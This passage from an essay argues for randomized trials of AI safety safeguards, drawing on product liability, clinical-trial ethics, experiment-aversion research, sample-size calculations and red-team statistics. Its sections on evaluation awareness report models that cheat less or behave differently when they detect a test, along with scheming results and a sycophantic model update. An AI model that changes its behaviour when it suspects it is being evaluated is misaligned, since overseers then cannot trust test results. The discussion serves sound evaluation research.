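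AI developers face similar lawsuits, possibly with less legal protection. Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields websites from liability for what their users post, but Olson reports that legal experts think it doesn't cover text a company's own model writes. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* describes wrongful-death and consumer-safety suits already facing OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking records on safety incidents and safeguards.

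Vanian wrote after the March verdicts that AI companies must now ask whether to keep funding research on how their products affect people or to suppress it. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour. These are worries and forecasts, and there is no public evidence that any AI developer has cut such research for legal reasons. *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, Eberly's summary of the CNBC report, names no developer that has cut it. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025) describes research losing ground at AI companies, but attributes this to the rush to sell products.

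The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because a study that a lawyer talked someone out of leaves little trace. The public learned about the advice given at Meta only because a court forced its release. On the other hand, legal risk evidently didn't stop OpenAI from publishing its wellbeing study with MIT in 2025, when social media companies were already facing hundreds of lawsuits.

### The duty to test

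The law also gives companies a reason to test, because they can be liable for dangers they *should* have known about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), which concerned an insulation worker who had developed asbestosis and cancer, a US appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert, keep up with research, and test its products as thoroughly as their dangers require. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American product law, similarly treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

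The duty to test is limited, because many American courts don't let people sue a company solely for failing to test its product. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the product was defective or lacked a proper warning, that it caused their injury, and that a reasonable test would have revealed the danger. The best evidence for these claims may have had to come from a study the company never ran. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 1997, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, that chemical manufacturers could therefore be better off not knowing whether their products were dangerous.

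Whether liability encourages a company to test a safeguard depends on the cost of fixing a problem and the damages the company would owe if it didn't know about the problem. Suppose a safeguard has a 30 percent chance of being useless. If it is useless, the company will owe $10 million in damages if it didn't know, and $30 million if it knew and did nothing. Fixing the safeguard in time prevents the harm and the damages.

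| Situation | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a free test |
|---|---|---|
| The fix costs $4 million | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| The fix costs $25 million | $3 million | $7.5 million |
| The fix costs $25 million, and courts treat an untested company as if it knew | $9 million | $7.5 million |

When the fix is cheap, the threat of damages gives the company a good reason to test. When the fix is expensive, the company does better not to test and to risk the $10 million, because a bad result would force it to either spend $25 million on the fix or pay $30 million. A strict duty to test removes that advantage because not knowing about the problem then costs the company as much as knowing.

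The example leaves out harm that has already happened. Even a cheap fix doesn't undo that harm, and the study may help earlier victims prove their case, so the legal risk is greatest when a company studies a product that millions of people have used for years. Testing a safeguard before launch is much less risky. The example also leaves out the benefit of a good result, which a developer could use in court to show that it took reasonable care. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to argue that they tried hard to protect users, and a controlled experiment would support that argument better than a list of features.

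### Making it safer to know

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. Without this rule, a company might leave a dangerous product unchanged for fear of seeming to admit fault. But many courts don't extend the protection to the investigation that led to the improvement. If a developer adds a break reminder, plaintiffs generally can't use the reminder to prove a defect, but they might be able to use the study that justified it.

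Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally can't use these reports to punish anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

A 2005 law created a similar arrangement for American hospitals. They can send analyses of medical errors to specialist patient-safety organizations, and plaintiffs usually can't obtain those analyses. Patients can still get their own medical records, so the law doesn't hide what happened to them.

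An AI developer could have similar protection if it sent its trial results to a regulator. Courts would not let plaintiffs use a failed trial to prove what the developer knew, but injured users could still obtain their own conversations and the developer's logs. A developer could abuse this protection by sending in everything embarrassing just to keep it out of court. Limiting the protection to trials the developer had registered in advance would help, and so would ending it if the developer kept advertising a safeguard that had failed.

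In 1997, the law professor Margaret Berger proposed the opposite remedy, which was to make companies liable for failing to investigate and disclose the risks of toxic products, even if victims couldn't prove that the product had caused their illness. This would increase the legal risk of not investigating rather than reduce the risk that comes with having the results. It would also expose companies to claims from people their products hadn't harmed.

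Meta's settlement with the states takes a third approach. An independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Officials may therefore learn whether hiding like counts helps teenagers without parents or other companies finding out.

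## Objections to withholding a safeguard

A company that isn't worried about lawsuits may still refuse to test a safeguard because it thinks leaving a control group unprotected would be wrong. If a filter keeps children away from harmful conversations, switching it off for half of them looks like putting them at risk to satisfy the company's curiosity.

This objection gets much of its force from the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 without treating the disease. Penicillin became the standard treatment during the 1940s, but the researchers kept it from the men and lied to them about the study. American rules on research with people are largely a response to that scandal.

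### When experts disagree

The Tuskegee researchers withheld a drug that doctors knew worked. Defenders of control groups reply that a proper trial takes place only when experts are in equipoise, meaning they are uncertain which group will do better, so nobody in either group is denied a known benefit.

If equipoise requires perfectly balanced evidence, almost no trial can meet the requirement. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that a doctor's hunch would upset the balance, as would the results from the first pair of patients. People who propose a trial of a new treatment usually have some reason to think it is better, so their trial would fail the requirement before it started.

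Freedman proposed a weaker requirement called *clinical equipoise*, which is honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. A doctor can strongly prefer one treatment, even for their own family, and still run the trial if competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman argued that good medicine rests on evidence that convinces the profession, so a doctor who ignores a private hunch isn't denying patients anything they are owed. The trial must also be good enough that its result could reasonably settle the disagreement, which rules out a study too small to change anyone's mind.

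By this standard, an engineer who is 80 percent sure that break reminders help can still test them if well-informed colleagues have doubts. Freedman also counts side effects. A filter that ends every conversation about suicide will probably stop some dangerous replies, but it may also cut off a frightened teenager who won't talk to anyone else. Experts might agree that it stops dangerous replies and still disagree about whether it does more good than harm.

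It is less clear who the experts are on an AI safeguard than on a heart drug. Thousands of independent doctors can argue about the drug, but the company that built the safeguard holds much of the evidence about it. That company could decide whether to declare itself uncertain based on whether it wants a trial. An outside panel would help, like the one in London that decided Cochrane's trial of coronary care units was ethical.

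### Permission for half, but not for all

People in a trial may want a say in whether they take part, even if neither group is worse off. But organizations often change their practices without asking anyone. The British paediatrician Richard Smithells complained in 1975 that he needed permission to give a drug to half of his patients, but not to give it to all of them.

If an untested drug is harmful, giving it to everyone hurts twice as many patients as a trial that gives it to half of them, and leaves no comparison group to reveal the harm. Testing Treatments' *Information and consent* concludes that doctors should follow the same standard of consent inside and outside trials. Meyer (2015), a bioethicist, goes further, arguing that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing an untested choice on everyone, and calls the opposite intuition the "A/B illusion".

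This double standard caused trouble for a project in Michigan led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University. According to Foubister, 103 intensive-care units used a five-step checklist to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that staff insert into patients' veins. The steps included washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. O'Reilly (2008) reports that infection rates fell by 66 percent on average. The project compared rates before and after units began using the checklist, and did not assign any unit to go without it.

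Then somebody telephoned the federal regulator, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), to complain that the researchers had no ethics board approval. Pronovost says in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs* that the Hopkins board had told the team the study was exempt. In late 2007, OHRP nevertheless ordered the hospitals to stop collecting data, and each hospital then needed approval from an ethics board.

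OHRP insisted that it had never stopped anyone from using the checklist. A Society of Hospital Medicine blog quotes OHRP as saying that hospitals could adopt checklists if they did so only because they believed in them. Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* reports that OHRP treated the project differently because its purpose was to find out whether the checklist reduced infections. Hospitals therefore needed permission only if they wanted to test the checklist.

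The regulator's aim was reasonable, since research can expose patients to risks they never hear about. But counting infections was probably the safest part of this project. After a public outcry, OHRP (2008) closed the case in February and let the hospitals keep using the checklist without having to follow the research rules.

These rules mainly cover research that the US government funds or that universities and hospitals have agreed to conduct under them. An AI developer can usually run A/B tests on its own product without an ethics board's approval, although a university partner may need it. For most developers, the public's reaction is therefore a bigger obstacle than the regulations.

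### Do people dislike experiments?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants in total. In the first study, 413 participants read a story, much like the Michigan case, about a hospital director who wants to reduce catheter infections. Some read that the director would print safety steps on every doctor's badge, and others that the director would put up posters. The rest read that the director would assign patients to badges or posters at random and compare the results.

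On a scale where 5 meant "very appropriate", participants gave the badges an average of 3.9, the posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7. The ratings were almost the same when the story added that all patients would later get whichever method saved more lives. Experiments also scored lower in six of seven other settings, including the design of self-driving cars. For example, 37 percent of participants objected to an experiment on retirement plans, while 19 percent objected to each of the two plans.

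The researchers also coded people's written explanations in four of the experiments. Among people who read about a trial, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, and 24 percent objected to experimenting on people, often using phrases such as "guinea pigs". Almost nobody made these complaints about the untested policies, although the stories didn't mention consent for those either.

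Doctors and nurses at Geisinger, a large American health system, reacted much as the public did. Yet in an earlier survey there, 98 percent of respondents, mostly clinicians, had agreed that good care depends on a health system that learns from evidence.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*, across six studies of company policies and experiments. Participants who accepted every policy in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they disliked one of the policies, they disliked the experiment, but less than they disliked the policy.

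Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain that average ratings can make people seem to object to experiments when they only object to one of the options being tested. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dessert containing either one is unacceptable to 30 percent, but an experiment that randomly assigns people one of the two desserts is unacceptable to 60 percent, even if none of them object to experiments. The fair comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the option they like least. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for seven of the earlier scenarios, the average ratings were practically the same, at 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the least-liked policies.

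Each participant in the original studies had rated only one option, so this estimate relied on pairing different people's answers. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, therefore asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. About a quarter objected to the experiment while objecting to neither policy. But 37 percent ranked the experiment as the best of the three options, and 44 percent as the worst. The exception was self-driving cars, the scenario closest to AI safety, where people on average rated the experiment above the policy they liked least.

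This answered the statistical objection, but Dietvorst and colleagues also had doubts about the stories themselves. A director who gives some patients badges and others posters could presumably use both, and so seems to be withholding a life-saving measure for no good reason. Someone who objects to that may still accept experiments in general.

The wording and choice of participants may matter as well. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) presented work with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis that challenged both earlier papers. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they ran seven studies and found aversion only when they copied an original one exactly. It disappeared when they made changes such as altering the wording, offering more possible answers and recruiting in several Western countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli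 (2023) reply that the new versions included long descriptions of hospitals, which may have made participants stop paying attention. Since several things changed at once, it is hard to tell which mattered.

Aversion also seems to depend on whether people think experts already know the answer. Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario and the group, between 28 and 57 percent rated a trial below the option they liked least, while 6 to 35 percent rated it above the option they liked most. But on average, respondents showed little or no aversion to trials of COVID drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was clear that doctors didn't yet know what worked. This is encouraging for AI developers, whose safeguards are also new, unless they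 have already assured the public that those safeguards work.

People may also disapprove of an experiment in a story but choose one when the decision has real consequences. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a scheme to help poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent picked a randomized experiment as the most moral option. When a separate group made choices that could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose the experiment, as did 67 percent of a small group of officials and charity workers. Participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the information. The policies were also harmless, involving a letter and a reminder inside the refrigerator, so people might choose differently if children's safety were at stake.

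Managers may therefore overestimate the opposition to experiments. Dur, Non and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, surveyed 2,114 Dutch voters and found majority support for experiments on five of six policies. When the researchers told politicians how voters felt, those who had underestimated voters' support became more favourable to experiments. An AI developer could learn a lot by asking its own users whether they support experiments.

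But managers may be right to worry about bad results. In an American study, *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, people trusted the institutions running a programme less after learning that it hadn't worked, though their support for policy experiments stayed high.

### Three backlashes

Opinion surveys are unlikely to reassure a technology manager who remembers the reaction to Facebook's 2012 experiment on its users. For one week that year, researchers randomly changed the emotional tone of the posts that some 700,000 users saw, to test whether emotions spread between friends, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. The effect was tiny, about one emotional word in every thousand that people wrote. The results caused an uproar when they came out in 2014, because nobody had asked for the users' consent beyond their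 acceptance of Facebook's general terms.

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the mental-health service Koko, announced that the service had used GPT-3 to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. Volunteers could edit the AI's drafts before sending them. Recipients rated these messages highly, but Koko withdrew the feature because simulated empathy felt empty. Many readers took the announcement to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that the messages carried a note that a bot had helped write them.

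The clearest case of deception was a University of Zurich study of how persuasive AI could be. From late 2024 to early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the study only afterwards. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

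One way to separate anger at experimenting from anger at what the experimenters did is to ask whether people would have objected if each organization had done the same thing to everybody without measuring anything. People would still have been outraged by a university that flooded Reddit with fake rape survivors, or by a service that secretly sent AI-written sympathy to people in distress, which is what many people thought Koko had done. Facebook is a harder case because its software was already choosing which posts people saw, and few users complained when the software changed. Experimenting probably did add to the anger there, though deliberately making some people's feeds gloomier is objectionable in itself.

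None of these studies withheld a safeguard, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to an honest safety trial. They do show the risk of letting users find out afterwards. A developer can announce that it is comparing two versions of a safety feature without telling each user which version they have, so announcing the trial need not spoil the comparison. It could also let people opt out, as long as it assigns the remaining users at random.

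A company can be blamed for a trial even if it is open about it. Suppose it gives a useless safeguard to a million users while another million go without it, and one user in 100,000 has a serious crisis during the trial. About ten users in each group will have a crisis. The ten in the control group will look like victims of the experiment, although the safeguard wouldn't have helped them. If the company had never built the safeguard, about 20 users would still have had a crisis, but nobody could have blamed a trial for it.

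### Testing without taking protection away

A developer can avoid much of this problem with a *phase-in design*, in which everyone eventually gets the safeguard, but in random order, as with the surgical checklists in Norway. Companies often release features gradually anyway. If a developer adds a safeguard for a random quarter of its users each week, it has a control group for three weeks, and nobody waits longer than they would in an ordinary four-week release. After that there is no control group, so the developer can't use the trial to find out whether people later learn to ignore the safeguard or get around it.

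Another option is to compare two strengths of the same safeguard, such as a break reminder after one hour and after two, so that everyone gets some protection. But if both groups do equally well, the developer can't tell whether both versions work or neither does. Trials that compare a new drug with an old one have the same difficulty. *The Ethics of Placebo-Controlled Trials* (2001) describes a polarized debate between people who thought placebos were necessary for sound results and people who objected to them when an effective treatment existed, and looks for a middle ground.

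The best way to test a new safeguard is often to leave the existing ones on for everyone and add the new one for half the users. The control group then keeps the protection it already had. This trial measures how much the new safeguard adds, but not whether the old ones work. Testing the old ones means removing something that users may rely on. If the company has promised parents that a filter is on, secretly turning it off would break that promise even if the filter is useless.

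Simulated users avoid the ethical problem almost entirely, because a failure hurts nobody. A developer can have one AI model play a lonely teenager or a persistent attacker, and repeat the same conversations with and without a safeguard. These tests are inexpensive, but they can't measure effects on real people, such as lost sleep, and the chatbot may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Simulations are therefore most useful for ruling out bad safeguards before a trial with people.

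A trial with an unprotected group needs a *stopping rule*, set in advance, to end it early if one group is clearly doing worse. In Freedman's terms, the trial should stop when no open-minded expert who saw the results would still prefer the losing option. The rule has to require strong evidence at the early checks. If researchers check five times and each time accept a result that chance alone would produce 5 percent of the time, their overall risk of a false alarm is about 14 percent. Someone outside the product team should do the checking, since the team may want the trial to continue or to end.

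### When everyone needs the safeguard

Withholding some safeguards from real users would be unacceptable, however well the developer designed the trial. The clearest examples are safeguards that stop people from getting help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The potential harm is enormous and irreversible, and most of the victims would never have used the product, so users could not consent on their behalf. Even if experts disagree about how well a filter works, a small chance that it prevents a catastrophe is reason enough to keep it on.

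Making the control group small wouldn't remove the danger. Suppose a developer switches off its weapons filter for a random 1 percent of accounts. An attacker who opens 69 accounts has an even chance of getting at least one without the filter, and can then do all the work from that account. Planning to stop the experiment at the first clear sign of harm doesn't help if that sign is an attack.

The same reasoning applies to filters against child sexual abuse material, and to giving some kind of crisis help to a user who says they are about to kill themselves. A developer can still compare two ways of wording that help, since experts may disagree about which is better. Briefly delaying break reminders, warnings about flattery and many limits on ordinary use usually does so little harm that a control group without them can be acceptable, particularly before the feature has launched.

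A developer can also test its weapons safeguards without putting the public at risk. It can give vetted testers two copies of a model in a secure setting, one with the filter and one without, and ask them to attempt harmless tasks that require skills similar to those used in weapons work. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep some experiments away from real users, but developers should still run those experiments in a laboratory.

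## Rare harms, short release cycles and weak measurements

A developer with no ethical objection to a trial may still argue that it wouldn't work. The harm may be too rare to measure, the test may differ too much from real use, or a new model may replace the old one before the results arrive. These problems are serious for some safeguards, but for others they don't justify skipping the trial.

### How many people a trial needs

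Suppose a trial counts how many people in each group suffer some harm. A standard approximation for the number of people each group needs is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of people harmed without the safeguard, and *p*₂ is the share harmed with it. The term in square brackets measures how much the two counts vary by chance. The researchers divide by the square of the difference they hope to detect, so detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times as many people.

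The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, and both of those numbers depend on how sure the researchers want to be. Using 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent if the safeguard does nothing. Using 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80 percent power).

| Share harmed without the safeguard | People per group if the safeguard halves the harm | People per group if it cuts the harm by a tenth |
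|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 148,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 15 million |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 1.5 billion |

To detect a safeguard that halves a rare harm, a trial needs about 47 cases in the control group and half as many in the safeguard group, however rare the harm is. Rarer harms take more people to produce that many cases. The trial in the earlier example, with a million users per group and about ten crises in each, would have needed 4.7 million users per group to detect a halving.

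Hardly any hospital trial could enrol 470,000 patients per group, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could do so with a tiny fraction of them. It could even enrol 47 million per group. For many harms to ordinary users, rarity is therefore a weak excuse for not running a trial.

The company can only count the cases it learns about. It can count conversations that mention suicide, but deaths happen outside the conversation, where it may not hear of them. If it learns of only one case in ten, the trial needs about ten times as many people.

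No trial could be large enough to test whether a safety intervention prevents a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because the control group would have to produce dozens of them. A single engineered epidemic would also harm people in both groups, so comparing the groups would not isolate the intervention's effect.

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the dangerous requests themselves instead of waiting for users to make them. If a model answers half of those requests without a safeguard and a quarter with one, the same formula gives a sample size of only 55 requests per group. A developer could run that test in an afternoon, but it would measure how often the model answers dangerous requests, not how often people are injured.

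### What a clean result proves

Developers often report that a model passed a safety test without a single failure. Kaur calculated how strong this evidence is. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 dangerous prompts, and a developer tests it on 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark. The model has a 59 percent chance of passing without a failure at the worse rate and a 77 percent chance at the better rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the worse one a probability of about 44 percent after a clean result.

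The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, seeing no failures cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. Even one failure would be evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average.

Larger tests help only up to a point. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result reduces the odds of the worse rate by less than half if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is this rare, since nobody has measured the rate well. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, so 520 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 520 different questions.

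A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones does more good than a longer test. Suppose a red team can break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them in the 1-in-1,000 example. But if the red team also breaks 90 percent of safe models, its failure to break a model is no evidence that the model is safe. A developer therefore needs to know how often its red team breaks both safe and unsafe models, and it could learn part of this by testing the team on a copy of its model with the safeguards removed.

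The rarity of some harms makes it hard to certify that a model will almost never fail. It interferes much less with comparing a model with and without a safeguard, because researchers can choose requests that the unprotected model often answers.

### When the measurement improves and patients die

Counting dangerous answers instead of injuries means relying on a surrogate outcome, which can be badly misleading, as a well-known example from medicine shows. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope that the drugs would save lives.

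The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, first reported in *Preliminary report* (1989), tested this idea. The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients. They then took only the 1,727 whose extra beats had gone down and randomly assigned each to stay on a drug or get a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs in the trial, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The board monitoring the trial had not expected this, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, and the researchers stopped that part of the study. The final count in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

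The drugs suppressed the extra beats but made fatal heart rhythm disturbances more common. A doctor who checked only the heart recordings would have thought the drugs were working.

A benchmark score can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse most medical questions. It will give harmful advice less often and score better on a test for such advice, but some users will turn to a worse source or go without help. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar problem, because users preferred the updated model even though it behaved worse.

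The comparison with heart drugs is too pessimistic in one respect. Extra heartbeats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them would not repair it. A dangerous answer from a model is often a necessary step towards the harm, because the attacker needs the instructions it contains. Refusals are therefore a fairly good surrogate for preventing misuse, at least when the attacker has no other source. They are a much worse surrogate for protecting a user's mental health, because refusing can itself do harm.

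The comparison with heart research is too optimistic for rare harms. Heart researchers could check their surrogate against deaths because 3 percent of the placebo group died within months, but a developer can't check a weapons benchmark against attacks that haven't happened. For more common harms, a developer could run one large trial that measures both the surrogate and the real outcome, then rely on the surrogate in later trials if the two agree.

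The Active Site trial was an attempt to measure something closer to the real outcome. Leading AI models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, which raised the fear that they could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience tried some of the work. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Assessors who didn't know the group assignments judged whether participants had completed each task.

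Only four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the other group. This result would have been hard to predict from the benchmarks. Participants with AI did get further at most steps, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. By the sample-size formula, reliably detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 percent would take about 320 people per group. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result is no reassurance about today's models. But it shows that a model can do very well on a benchmark without helping beginners nearly as much as its score suggests.

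### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicated OpenAI's results on scheming. It is a failure of blinding, and it can spoil a trial much as patients can spoil a drug trial if they feel better because they know they are taking the real drug.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of runs in one test, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

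A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Researchers can test whether the thought changes its behaviour by running a controlled experiment on the awareness itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat and, in one arm of the comparison, added a line telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring behaviour. The added line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 percent to 7 percent. It barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 percent to 53 percent. The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

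A model can look less safe in tests than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work.

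Other experiments show that a prompt's wording can matter as much as the suggestion that it is a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 openly available models the same harmful requests in different framings. On average, the models complied 4.8 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 5.8 points less often when it stressed that the situation was real. Perhaps both framings just made the models more careful.

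Researchers can still blind the person or program that scores the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used a judge that could not see whether a prompt had mentioned a safety test, and found that the mention increased refusals in all four models and all six languages. Blinding the judge protects against biased scoring, but it doesn't stop a model from responding differently when it detects a test.

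Researchers also can't always tell when a model has noticed that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, without mentioning an evaluation. Anthropic therefore looks for signs of awareness inside the model as well as in its text. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs linking awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company reported this figure with little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because outsiders need to know the size of the effect to decide how far to discount the audit.

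A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. Suppose a new training method cuts bad behaviour in real use from 20 percent to 10 percent, but a model that suspects a test behaves badly only 1 percent of the time, with or without the training. The test will show no difference, and the developer may discard a good method. A developer can also make the opposite mistake, crediting a method with improving behaviour when it only made the model better at spotting tests. Better test-spotting may account for part of o3's improvement.

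An A/B test in a live product largely avoids this problem because users in both groups are having real conversations, so there is nothing artificial for the model to detect. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to test break reminders, warnings and many filters in the product, not a reason to skip the trial. It is a more serious obstacle to testing whether a model would blackmail someone or sabotage its work, because nobody should give the model a real opportunity to do so. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a partial solution that combines fixed tests with simulations of real use and monitoring of what models do during training and inside the company.

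### The same question in a different format

Test conditions can change a model's results even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Most benchmarks put questions directly to a model, while many products wrap the model in a *scaffold*, software that breaks up tasks, passes messages between copies of the model or lets it use tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. The preregistered main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers.

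Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. The third, which divides a question into pieces and then combines the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, or roughly one extra unsafe answer in every 14. This was partly because the software usually dropped the choices when it divided up a multiple-choice question, so most copies of the model were answering a different kind of question.

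In one comparison, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so these gaps reflect the measurement more than the models.

An average could hide large differences between models. On one set of questions about sycophancy, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A developer that tested a safeguard on one model in one format would learn little about its effect on another model in another format.

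But a developer can still make a fair comparison if it keeps these conditions the same in both groups. A multiple-choice test may overstate a model's safety by 10 points both with and without a safeguard, and the difference between the two scores could still be right. The bigger risk is comparing this year's score with last year's after the test format has changed. Developers should test in the setup that customers use, which they can do much more easily than outsiders.

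### Time, money and staff

Anthropic recently made three releases in ten weeks, leaving little time between models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had ten business days of access to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, and published its assessment on 1 September 2026, the day the model came out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

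The Active Site trial could not have fitted into that gap. Its participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants.

The laboratory study with 153 beginners cost $1.9 million, about as much as building some of the leading biology benchmarks, and very little for a company that trains frontier models. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one organizer says the main constraint is skilled staff, especially people who are excellent at running operations, rather than money. That is plausible for a study of this kind. It is a weaker excuse for a company that already employs people to run A/B tests, though they may know little about measuring psychological harm.

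The same post recommends running trials about every six months, separately from the release schedule, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. A developer could then tighten its safeguards if a trial went badly. This works only if a few months of extra risk are tolerable and the developer can still change the product, so it doesn't work for models whose weights have been publicly downloadable, because those can't be recalled.

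Short release cycles are also a weaker objection to testing safeguards than to testing models, because developers can reuse a safeguard on later models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had already used on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A trial of those safeguards begun on Fable 5 would still have been useful when Opus 5.5 came out, although Anthropic would have needed to check that the new model hadn't changed the result.

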